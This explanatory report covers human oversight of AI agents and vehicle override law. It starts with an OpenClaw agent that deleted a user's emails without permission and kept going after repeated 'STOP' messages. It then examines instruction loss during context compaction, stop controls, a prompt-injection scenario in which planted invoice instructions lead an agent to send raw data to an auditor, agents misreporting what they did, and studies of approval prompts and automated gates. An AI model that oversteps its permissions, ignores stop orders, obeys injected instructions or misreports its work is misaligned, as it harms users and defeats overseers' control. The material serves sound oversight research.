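
The screenshot shows the agent running one command after another. A comment in one of them reads "Nuclear option" and describes moving everything older than 15 February to the trash, apart from emails on a list to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. Over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and "killed all the processes on the host", as she later told the agent in a message reproduced in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

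The size of the loss is uncertain. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports more than 200 emails. The agent's own count of "hundreds" included emails it had only archived. Email in the trash is usually recoverable for a while, so Yue may have got some back.

The cause is not fully settled either. Compaction is Yue's own explanation, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* also quotes her as saying that she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one. When she asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This reply is only weak evidence against her explanation, because her question had just repeated the instruction, and a language model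 can produce such an answer whether or not the instruction was in its context when it deleted the emails.

Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" and said weeks of good results on the test inbox had made her overconfident. If that inbox was too small to trigger compaction, testing on it would not have revealed the problem.

### An instruction stored only in the conversation

A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once. OpenClaw runs its model using software called Pi. *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026), by Earendil, the company behind Pi, explains what happens when the window fills up. Pi keeps the most recent messages word for word, by default about 5 to 20 turns, and has a model summarize everything older, with sections for the goal, progress and key decisions. Earendil compares a good summary to the briefing that one shift gives the next.

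This description dates from August, and the details may have been different in February. But the general method makes an instruction like Yue's easier to lose. She gave it at the start, so it would have been among the older messages, while the recent ones were probably mostly email listings. Pi could therefore have kept the latest emails in full and condensed her instruction about what to do with them. It could have written a summary that included the goal of clearing the inbox and the fact that the work was half done, but omitted that the agent had no permission to delete anything.

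Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, re-created the situation with another model and Pi's summary instructions. Their agent could list, read and delete emails, but had orders not to act until told. Before compaction, it deleted no emails in 100 sessions. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 of those sessions.

| | Sessions | Sessions with unapproved deletions |
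|---|---|---|
| Summary kept the instruction | 25 | 2 |
| Summary lost the instruction | 75 | 28 |
| All sessions after compaction | 100 | 30 |

In one session, the summary described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, when the original request was for suggestions. The 100 sessions combined 20 random starting points with five ways of telling the agent to continue, so they are less informative than 100 independent trials. They make Yue's explanation plausible but can't establish what happened in her case.

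More capable models lose instructions too. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents a long programming task with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and after ten compactions about two were missing. In records of real sessions between programmers and agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Lost prohibitions are also harder to recover. An agent can work out what it was building by rereading its own files, but "don't touch the database" may exist only in the conversation.

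The simplest remedy is to keep such instructions out of the summary. Wang and colleagues used a separate step to extract the user's constraints and attach them to the compacted conversation. This preserved more than 90% of them, compared with an average of 17% for the ordinary methods they tested. Claude Code reads standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md. In *What survives /compact in Claude Code*, a developer writing as rulestack found that the main file's rules came back after all eight compactions in a test. OpenClaw has a similar memory file, and Yue's agent added her rule to it after the deletions.

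Software can also free space in the context window without rewriting the user's messages, for example by replacing old tool results with a short placeholder. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review of research on long-running agents, cites an experiment in which agents using this method solved as many programming tasks as agents using summaries, at lower cost. The method would have suited Yue's case well, since the text filling the window was mostly email and she didn't need the agent to remember all of it.

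All of these remedies preserve the instruction as text, which a model can still fail to follow. When Wang and colleagues repeated the constraint to their agent after compaction, it still deleted emails without approval in 13 of 100 sessions. A rule enforced outside the model does not depend on the model following it. OpenClaw's documentation page *Slash commands* (April 2026) lists a setting, `/exec`, that can deny all shell commands, allow only those on a list, or ask the user every time. Compaction cannot remove this setting because it is not part of the conversation.

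The setting is a blunt way to protect an inbox, though. Yue's agent also searched her email by running shell commands, so a rule to ask every time would have prompted her for each search, which tends to cause approval fatigue. Read-only access to the mailbox would have fitted her instruction much better, because the agent could have suggested deletions but not carried them out.

### Stop messages and stop controls

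In OpenClaw, unlike in conversation, the exact wording of a request to stop mattered a great deal. Messages first reach a program called the gateway, which normally passes them to the model but acts on certain commands itself. A code change from the week of the incident, OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, shows that until then the gateway had recognised only the command `/stop` and six words that each had to be the entire message: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt".

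None of Yue's messages matched a stop command. The gateway processed "STOP OPENCLAW" as ordinary conversation, although it looks like a more forceful version of "stop". Readers later told her that a plain "stop" command was built into the software, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. A messaging app's text box would not have shown her that this command existed.

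A queue setting determines how OpenClaw handles an ordinary message sent during a run. OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026), a copy of OpenClaw's documentation kept by a related project, lists the January default, and OpenClaw's *Command queue* lists the later one.

| Handling of a message sent during a run | When the model receives it | Effect on the current work |
|---|---|---|
| Collect (default in January 2026) | After the run ends, together with other waiting messages | None |
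| Steer (default by July 2026) | After the current tool calls finish | Continues, but the model may change course |
| Interrupt | In a new run that starts at once | Stops |
| Recognised stop phrase | Not passed on as a request | Stops, along with any waiting messages |

Yue's setting is unknown. If she had the January default, her three orders would have waited in the queue until the agent had finished with her inbox. OpenClaw's developers had an understandable reason for that default, since runs cost money and can interfere with each other when several messages arrive close together, such as when someone splits one thought across three texts. But the default preserves the assumption that user and agent take turns, which has already failed by the time a person needs to shout "stop".

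The developers responded with a release that added a long list of stop phrases in several languages (OpenClaw, 2026). OpenClaw's update feed dates the release to 25 February, two days after Yue's post. The release notes don't mention her, but the new list includes all three of her orders. An earlier version of the change would have excluded one of them, as it included a test to make sure that "do not do that" would not stop the agent.

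A longer list of stop phrases helps, but it can't cover every way people might phrase the order. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* still doesn't list "stop deleting my email". Looser matching would catch that phrase, but might also end a run when a user writes "stop me if this is a bad idea".

The newer default offers some protection because an unrecognised order reaches the model during the run, but the order does not interrupt a command already running. One comment in Yue's screenshot reads "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If the agent had put that whole loop into a single command, a steering message would have reached the model only after the loop had cleared the inbox.

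A dedicated stop control avoids both problems because it needs no interpretation and does not wait for the model. OpenClaw's web interface already had a Stop button in February, but Yue was using a messaging app on her phone. A good stop control also has to handle queued work, because a message left in the queue could restart the agent. OpenClaw now cancels queued messages before it ends the active run.

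Even then, "stop" may not end processes that the agent has left running in the background. According to OpenClaw's documentation, users should ask the agent to kill these, so they are again relying on the agent to act on a request. Nous Research's *Slash Commands Reference* describes a `/stop` command for its agent that kills all running background processes directly.

### Orders, emails and permissions in one stream

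A chat thread between two people shows who wrote what, but a model's context window mixes many more kinds of content. According to Anthropic's *Context window*, Claude Code's context window holds the user's instructions, the files the model has read, its own responses, and content that never appears in the user's terminal. Yue's instruction to wait for approval was one sentence in a context window that also held a large volume of other people's email.

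Some of that text may contain instructions. Several readers warned Yue that a stranger could send her an email written to hijack the agent, which would have access to all her linked accounts. The model is supposed to treat the email as information and Yue's message as an order, but it receives both as text.

When an AI system summarises its stored memories, a passing remark can end up looking like an authorisation. The review of long-running agents describes this failure, called "authority collapse", in which the system keeps a claim but drops the limits on its use. It happened in 48 of the 49 combinations of memory system and model that researchers tested. Labelling each memory with how much authority its source had eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. The problem resembles the one in Claude Code's auto mode, where the classifier sometimes treated a vague request as consent, but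 here the software has discarded the information needed to judge whether an action was authorised.

OpenClaw partly separates these channels with a slash at the start of a message. According to OpenClaw's *Slash commands*, the gateway handles some commands itself and strips others, including the permission settings, from a message before the model sees it. An email therefore cannot change those settings just by persuading the model that the user wants them changed. Nous Research distinguishes the user's intentions further, with separate commands to stop background work, add a note to the current task, and save a request for the next turn.

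However, both kinds of input still go through one text box. A user who types "don't delete anything else" may believe they have taken away a permission, when they have only given the model advice. OpenClaw confirms that a run keeps its original authority when a new message arrives partway through. To withdraw the permission, the user has to know that a separate command exists. This resembles mode confusion in cockpits, because similar words typed in the same place can have quite different effects.

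### The agent's account of its own work

A user can inspect all of a chatbot's work by reading its reply, but an agent's reply only describes its work, and many users see little else. OpenClaw hides most messages about its tools unless the user turns on "verbose" or a similar setting. In February, an earlier edition of its *Slash commands* documentation advised keeping "verbose" off in normal use.

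Yue could evidently see the commands, so she caught the deletions as they happened. Someone who saw only the agent's messages might not have found out until they read the final report or saw an empty inbox. The notice that compaction is complete also appears in verbose mode, according to OpenClaw (2026), but a user would need to read the summary itself to learn that an instruction was missing.

The agent's later explanations deserve the same caution. It assured Yue that the deletions would not happen again, because it had written her rule into memory. It may well have done so, but it could not guarantee that it would obey the rule.

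A better source is a log that the harness writes as each action happens. OpenClaw saves a full transcript of every turn that users can open, and more recent versions have a session list that shows which sessions have produced output in the background. These records contain the commands themselves, so they don't depend on what the model reports. However, an agent with unrestricted access to the computer could alter a file stored there, so a fully independent log has to be kept somewhere the agent cannot write.

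People also need a log they can use when something goes wrong. A transcript on the Mac mini was little help to Yue while she was on her phone. For an inbox, the most useful log would probably be a plain list of the emails the agent had moved, with a button to put them back.

Saving everything doesn't guarantee that the agent will consult it, either. Salle and colleagues saved the full conversation to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it, but this did not improve results on any of their three sets of tasks. In *The locked chat* (EshAlora, 2026), a user of Claude's app describes a story of more than six thousand messages in which the model lost track of recent scenes after compaction. The app had a system for storing the full text, but by the model's account the older part came back as "content redacted". The app gave no warning.

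### The case for chat

Yue's instruction supports the case for chat as well as the case against it. She wanted the agent to look through one inbox, form an opinion about each email and wait. Few designers would have built a button for that, but chat let her ask for it in one sentence.

Wang and colleagues give another example, in which a user asks an agent to tell Sarah they will be late, "but show me the draft before sending anything from now on". They sort such conditions into five kinds, covering what the agent does, what information it reveals, how it goes about the task, which of several acceptable answers it prefers, and how it presents the result. A permission setting can enforce many conditions of the first kind, but it has no good way to express a preference for morning trains unless the fare is ridiculous. Programmers also write such conditions in practice, and the study collected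 126 from their ordinary descriptions of software problems.

Chat also lets people supervise work from almost anywhere without learning a new program. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes the security firm Snyk on OpenClaw users who build websites from their phones while putting babies to sleep. These testimonials come from enthusiasts. The same convenience also let Yue start a task from a device she could not easily use to stop it. But a control panel that worked only at the Mac mini would have removed much of her reason to have the agent.

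Developers of these tools disagree more about how much one thread should carry than about chat itself. Earendil's engineers defend compaction because starting a new conversation discards earlier decisions and unfinished work. They also concede that a fresh start may be better, since models perform worse as the context grows. The developers of OpenClaw and of Nous Research's agent have kept the text box but added separate commands for stopping and queueing. Tom's Hardware summed up the view of Yue's critics by calling an order left in the main chat "borderline guaranteed to be forgotten".

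The experiments on compaction largely support that criticism of chat as a place to store rules, but it is much less persuasive against chat as a way to state them. A user could type a condition in ordinary words, and the harness could store it as a rule, show it to the user for confirmation and enforce it until the user lifts it. The extraction step that Wang and colleagues built does the first part of this, although it passes the rule back to the model as text. The harder part is translating the user's words into a rule, because software would have to decide, for example, whether "don't action" also forbids marking an email as read. The user would have to check that interpretation, but only once for each rule instead of once for each command.

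## Experiments with other approval designs

People approve too many dangerous actions at ordinary prompts. The approve button may be the cause, but the prompt may also show too little information or appear at the wrong moment. Researchers have begun to test the last two explanations by keeping the button and changing what the prompt shows or when it appears.

### An allowed recipient and a forbidden file

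Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". A note from one supplier contains planted instructions, which lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. It has permission to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. Even a careful reader would probably approve, because the approval prompt doesn't show where the file's contents came from.

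In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) use the term "cumulative violation" for an action that is allowed on its own but completes a forbidden sequence. A reviewer can recognise one only by considering the proposed action together with earlier ones, whereas a payment to a prohibited recipient is visible in the request itself. Their alternative prompt, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, follows four principles.

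| Principle | What the user sees in the invoice example |
|---|---|
| Restate the user's intent | The original restriction, "summary totals only", word for word |
| Show the exact action | The tool, file and recipient as recorded, with a new check if they change after review |
| State the combined effect | One statement that the file came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor |
| Make every claim checkable | Links to the recorded steps behind the statement, with any gaps in the evidence marked |

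The prompt does not label the email a violation, so the user still has to compare its effect with the restriction.

The ledger can't rely on the agent to report where the file came from, since the agent may be following an attacker's instructions. Instead, a separate program records each tool call and its effects. For every new file, it also records the sources of everything the agent read to make it. Knowing the sources is not enough, because a legitimate file of totals also comes from the raw rows, so the program also has to consider what the agent did with those rows.

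### Eighty reviewers and four prompts

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four prompts. Each person reviewed 12 proposed actions, half of them violations, which gave 960 decisions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
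| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Details, original restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Participants got more information in the third prompt than in the first, and unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points. The ledger had the same facts as the log in a more useful arrangement, and unsafe approvals fell by another 8.3 points. It makes sense that information helped more. With only a short description, nobody could have known what was in report.csv. People with the log already had that information, so a better arrangement could help only those who would otherwise have missed it. The 22.5-point drop also combines two changes of prompt, which lowered unsafe approvals by 11.7 and 10.8 points.

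The benefit of organising the information is uncertain because the two groups differed by only ten unsafe approvals. One group of 20 participants approved 39 of 120 unsafe actions with the log, and another group of 20 approved 29 of 120 with the ledger. A single participant who approved everything would add six unsafe approvals to a group's total. After adjusting for differences such as task and workflow length, Hossain and colleagues estimated a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. The ledger probably helps, but the data are compatible with no benefit. For violations that depended on several intermediate steps, where help seems most necessary, participants approved 7 of 30 with each version.

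Better information also takes longer to read. At the median speeds, 100 prompts would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the ledger. If one action in 100 were a violation and people behaved as they did in the study, the additional 28 minutes would stop about 0.3 more violations. Each additional violation stopped would therefore take roughly an hour and a half of extra reading and come with about 19 more refusals of legitimate actions. This might be worthwhile for bank transfers, but hardly anyone would accept it for routine file edits. Real reviewers might also do worse, because people who rarely see a violation tend to stop looking for one.

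Missing information therefore explains much of why ordinary prompts fail, but not all of it. Participants who had the ledger still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe actions.

### Faster checking and false confidence

Users often check an agent's finished work using a trace, a record of the steps it took. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such traces with Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

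In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent gave a wrong answer in ten of the 12 completed attempts. In six of those ten, it could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it instead, and only three participants noticed.

The second study compared ways of summarising the trace. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers as wrong when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The designs were tested on different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but participants' explanations suggest a reason for the gap. People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it misread the price there.

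In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the relevant parts of the trace and compared this display with the ordinary one. Participants made 48 judgments with each display.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

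The new display seems to have made people faster and more confident without making them much more accurate. With so few participants, only the rise in confidence could be distinguished from no effect, and only barely.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the checklist's green ticks contributed to the false confidence. They had prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so participants saw a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting a requirement. The Cumulative Consent Ledger avoids this problem by recording tool calls independently. But all its statements in the user study were accurate, so nobody yet knows whether people would catch a false one. Hossain and colleagues propose testing this next.

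### When to ask for confirmation

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models a task as a series of steps, each with some chance of going wrong. An error spoils every later step until the user finds it, so the timing of checks affects how much work is spoiled. At each checkpoint, the user either confirms the result or looks through the steps since the last checkpoint for the first mistake, corrects it, and waits while the agent redoes the work from there. The model calculates which checkpoints minimise the expected total time.

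One of their tasks was an eight-step shopping trip in which the agent got each step right 87.5% of the time, so the chance of completing all eight correctly was 0.875⁸, or about 34%. Each step took 20 seconds to redo. If the agent makes its first mistake at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. A check after step 4 would reduce that to three steps and 60 seconds. If the first mistake comes at step 7, the user spends time on the early check without finding an error.

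Zhou and colleagues tested the model's schedule on 48 people who supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Average completion time fell from 264.7 seconds with a single check at the end to 228.9 seconds with intermediate checks, and 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks. The schedule cut completion time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

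The error rates came from older agents. An agent that got 99% of steps right would finish the same shopping task correctly 92% of the time, leaving much less reason to interrupt. The model assumes that users notice an error when they reach a checkpoint, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that they often don't. It also counts only time, so it would treat a wrong item in a shopping basket and a permanently deleted folder alike if the agent could repeat either step in 20 seconds. Zhou and colleagues accept this limit and suggest that future systems could require checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

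*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes another approach, in which the agent reviews its own work after events such as a tool failure, ten tool calls or five minutes of execution. It asks the user only about consequential choices it cannot resolve. This greatly reduces interruptions, but the agent has to recognise which choices are consequential. In the invoice example, an agent that had accepted the planted instructions might see nothing to ask about.

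### Reviewing plans and editing actions

Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions, which suggests they give plans more thought. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later command. The invoice user would have been right to approve a plan to "send the auditor the totals", and the agent would still have sent the wrong file.

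*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Getting involved in planning or execution helped people fix mistakes, but it did not align their trust with the agent's performance. Plausible plans misled them. Involvement also took considerable mental effort, reduced people's confidence in their decisions, and in some tasks made the plan worse.

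Software developers take similar shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) studied 17 developers, who mostly gave agents small tasks, so they could review the work afterwards instead of watching it. That approach is less suitable for tasks that run for hours or change things outside the project.

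Letting users edit an action helps those who want to change it rather than accept or reject it. When prompted for approval in Magentic-UI, four of the 12 participants in the first study wanted to propose an alternative. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, already offers "edit" alongside "approve" and "reject". With that option, the invoice user could replace the attachment without explaining the whole task again, but they would first have to notice that the attachment was wrong.

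### Rules that users write in advance

Users could also decide once, before the agent starts, what it may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

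| Design | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time, including setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| Model refers some actions | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| User's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

The rules did worst because people mostly used them to postpone the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them, compared with 40% for people who reviewed every action.

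Those two rates are not quite comparable, because participants who had chosen "never" for a category got no prompts for it, so those who did get prompts were a more permissive group. Yan also assigned some later recruits directly to the rules group instead of at random. But neither point explains why the rules group did no better overall. Participants may have felt that setting rules had already dealt with the risk, though the study did not test this.

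Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake. All 31 people in the rules group who received the prompt let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and many real travellers would welcome that call. Approving the lounge pass is harder to justify, but participants weren't spending their own money.

Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved, so hidden details can't explain these approvals. People knew they were approving the purchase of a lounge pass. They may have considered whether the purchase seemed acceptable rather than whether anyone had asked for it. Showing the original request beside the action, as the ledger does, would at least make it easier to compare the two.

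### Designing for the overseer's attention and skill

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that a better prompt is enough, because in their view "oversight degrades the overseer", in both attention and skill. They want developers to treat the overseer's needs as being as important as the agent's abilities, and they group their proposals into six kinds:

- **Deliberate friction:** users record their own judgment before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question about what their approval assumes.
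- **Choice of decisions:** the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents the changes together, and software checks anything that needs no judgment.
- **Monitoring of oversight:** organisations track whether reviews are getting shorter while approval rates stay the same, or plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.
- **Training:** reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI.
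- **Scheduling:** reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks.
- **Roles:** the person who approves an action has the expertise to judge it and does not benefit from its approval.

They also warn of a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as signs of success when training a model, careless approvals will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries will encourage more careless approvals.

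Mitchell and colleagues reject the argument that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They point out that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of a long task. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. They expect better explanations and logs to help but not to solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong or encourage too much trust, and no display can relieve the fatigue of someone who has been approving actions all day. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results support the first part of this argument.

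The third objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as AI systems grow better aligned with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on future advances, while people need protection now. They add that training on users' preferences may not help, because users often prefer fluent, agreeable answers that make them less sceptical.

Mitchell and colleagues' case is strongest on attention, where experiments on prompts and warnings support it. The evidence that using agents erodes skill over time is more indirect, and includes self-reports and a study of brain activity during essay writing with AI. The proposals also suit some users better than others. A hospital can rotate its reviewers, but someone running an agent from a phone has no one to take over. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use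 the data to judge performance.

Data & Society, the institute where Passi works, argues in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) that users often serve as the safety mechanism without the authority or resources to supervise an agent, so they risk being held responsible for failures that others helped cause. The institute wants the companies that build and deploy agents to share that responsibility.

### Automated checks for routine actions

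Another option is to stop asking people about routine actions, as Claude Code's auto mode does. Hossain and colleagues also tested the program behind their ledger as an automatic gate, with no human reviewer. They ran two small open-weight models through 120 attempted attacks each. The gate cut runs with unauthorised effects from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. With the gate, each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

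The gate let through about 10% of unsafe proposals, while people using the ledger let through 24%. The two tests used different cases, so the comparison is rough. The gate also detected fewer cumulative violations when part of the record of the agent's actions was missing, 64% instead of 86%.

Yan's experiment offers more direct evidence. The model in the second group referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, and people approved 46% of them. Blocking these actions instead would have stopped them all. But the model also referred three of the 11 actions the task required, so someone would have had to unblock those.

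Mitchell and colleagues accept automated checks and fixed limits on what an agent may do alone, but they disagree with full replacement for the decisions that remain. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a gate should handle the clear cases and send people those where evidence is missing, stating what is missing. This would use human attention much more efficiently, since five ledger prompts a day would take less than three minutes at the study's median speed. But the person answering these prompts may know little about the work behind them, as with auto mode's rare prompts.

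No study described here tested how well people review prompts after weeks in which the gate had handled nearly everything. A company could test this by occasionally inserting a harmless fake violation among the remaining prompts, much as Anthropic did with its paid testers, and recording whether the reviewer refuses it. If the reviewer misses one, Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a change of task or retraining.

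## Laws that require a human override

A developer can remove a stop button from the next version of a product unless a law requires one. Some laws require a specific control, such as a foot brake. Others specify what a person must be able to do and let the manufacturer choose the control.

### Driver assistance under UN Regulation 171

The UN Economic Commission for Europe hosts the forum where governments agree on common vehicle rules. One of these rules, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), covers Level 2 systems such as Tesla's Autopilot. It says the driver must be able to "safely override or deactivate the system at any time", and defines driver override as "any action taken by the driver to temporarily intervene" using the brake, transmission, accelerator or steering.

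The pedals work almost as they did with cruise control. If the driver brakes harder than the system, speed control stops and cannot resume until the driver takes a separate action. If the driver accelerates harder than the system, the driver's input overrides speed control, which later resumes by itself. Turning the wheel overrides the automatic steering, and this must take no more than 50 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. The system may stay active throughout, provided the driver's input has priority.

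A manufacturer can therefore still build a car that keeps steering while the driver holds down the accelerator, as the Tesla did at Key Largo. But the car must now monitor the driver's eyes as well as hands. Above 10 km/h, it must request attention once the driver has looked away for 5 seconds, and add a sound or vibration within another 3. If the driver still does not respond, it must begin a safe stop within another 10 seconds. The rules for these warnings make no exception for a driver who is pressing the accelerator. However, the car may not be able to complete the stop, since pressing the accelerator overrides its speed control.

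Regulation 171 also allows a kind of approval prompt, in which a car proposes a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and waits for the driver to confirm it. The car must have a justifiable reason for the proposal, and it may not start the manoeuvre while it is warning the driver to pay attention. After the driver confirms, the car must still do its own check that the lane is clear and that the reason for the manoeuvre still exists. The driver can also see the lane, whereas a programmer approving a command often cannot see what it will do.

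### When a car may suppress the driver's input

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane at up to 130 km/h. It applies on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions of traffic. The driver may use the car's screens for other activities but must be available to take over.

While the car is driving itself, the driver may knock a pedal by accident, so the system requires more evidence that the driver wants control. Pressing the brake or accelerator past a threshold triggers a "transition demand", a request to take over. Pressing the pedal switches the system off only if the driver is also holding the steering wheel. The force and time needed to override the steering depend partly on whether the driver is attentive, which the system assesses from gaze or head movement.

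| Driver's input | Regulation 171, driver assistance | Regulation 157, automated lane keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Brake, harder than the system | Overrides speed control until the driver reactivates it | Overrides speed control and triggers a request to take over |
| Accelerator, harder than the system | Overrides speed control, which later resumes | May override speed control, but the system must still meet its safety requirements; triggers a request to take over |
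| Steering wheel | Overrides automatic steering, with at most 50 newtons of effort | Overrides automatic steering above a threshold that varies with attention |
| Input that creates an imminent risk of collision | No exception in the override rules | System may reduce or suppress the input |

Under the exception in the last row of the table, the effect of a driver's input "may be reduced or suppressed by the system" if the system detects that the input has created an imminent risk of collision. This contradicts the statement in the introduction to Regulation 157 that there is "always the possibility for the driver to override the system, at any time".

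A collision is "imminent" if braking at less than 5 metres per second squared could not prevent it. Stopping from 130 km/h at that rate takes about 130 metres, so a collision with a stationary obstacle closer than that would count as imminent. The car is not allowed to refuse an input merely because its software would have chosen a different speed or lane. The exception is still much broader than the one for pedal-error systems, because it covers every control, including the steering wheel.

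Suppressing the driver's steering input is easier to justify for automated lane keeping than for driver assistance, since the driver may have been reading a moment earlier. But the system may be wrong. A driver might swerve to avoid debris that the sensors have missed, and the car might resist because it has detected a vehicle in the next lane. Regulation 157 permits suppression without requiring it, so manufacturers have to weigh these risks themselves.

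The car must also record each time it reduces or suppresses an input, with a timestamp accurate to within a second. Investigators could then distinguish a driver who did nothing from one whose input the car blocked. The parties to the Key Largo lawsuit had no such simple record of what the accelerator had disabled.

### American rules for cars without pedals

The United States is not among the 57 parties the United Nations lists for Regulation 157. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which NHTSA acknowledges were written when every vehicle had a human driver.

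Federal law guarantees drivers a familiar way to stop a car but not a familiar way to speed it up. *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*, in the federal government's online code (eCFR), requires drivers to operate the main brakes "by means of a foot control". That wording was still in force on 10 August 2026. No federal standard requires an accelerator pedal, as NHTSA confirmed to Cannon (2026) in *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*.

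Zoox, which Amazon owns, built a robotaxi that no human drives. It certified the vehicle under what it considered a reasonable reading of the standards. But NHTSA held that such vehicles still needed certain hand and foot controls, windscreen wipers and mirrors, as Zoox acknowledged in a letter to the regulator. In August 2025 the company applied for an exemption from parts of eight standards. Its legal basis, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026), was that compliance would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that met the standards.

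NHTSA granted Zoox the exemption from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. It allows Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*). NHTSA will also issue operating authorisations, which it can expand as the technology matures (NHTSA, 2026, official notice). This arrangement gives NHTSA more continuing control than a pedal requirement does, but it would be hard to repeat for every manufacturer.

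Developing a car that depends on an exemption is also risky. Transport Topics (2026) reports that General Motors stopped work on its Origin in 2024, partly because of regulatory uncertainty over the vehicle's missing controls.

In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to change the braking standard. Vehicles designed never to have a human driver would no longer need hand or foot brake controls, but automated vehicles that people can also drive would still need them, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*. All vehicles would still have to stop within the same distances.

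*NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, shows how much of the existing standard's wording assumes a driver's foot on a pedal. The standard measures stopping distance from the moment force reaches the brake pedal. Under the proposal, testers would measure it from the moment the driving system sends its electronic command if the car has no pedal. The system controlling the brakes would have to be on board, so a manufacturer could not rely solely on commands from outside the vehicle. Crowell & Moring also point out that a passenger could press a brake pedal, accidentally or deliberately, and interfere with the automated driving, so a pedal that is normally a safeguard could be a hazard in a robotaxi.

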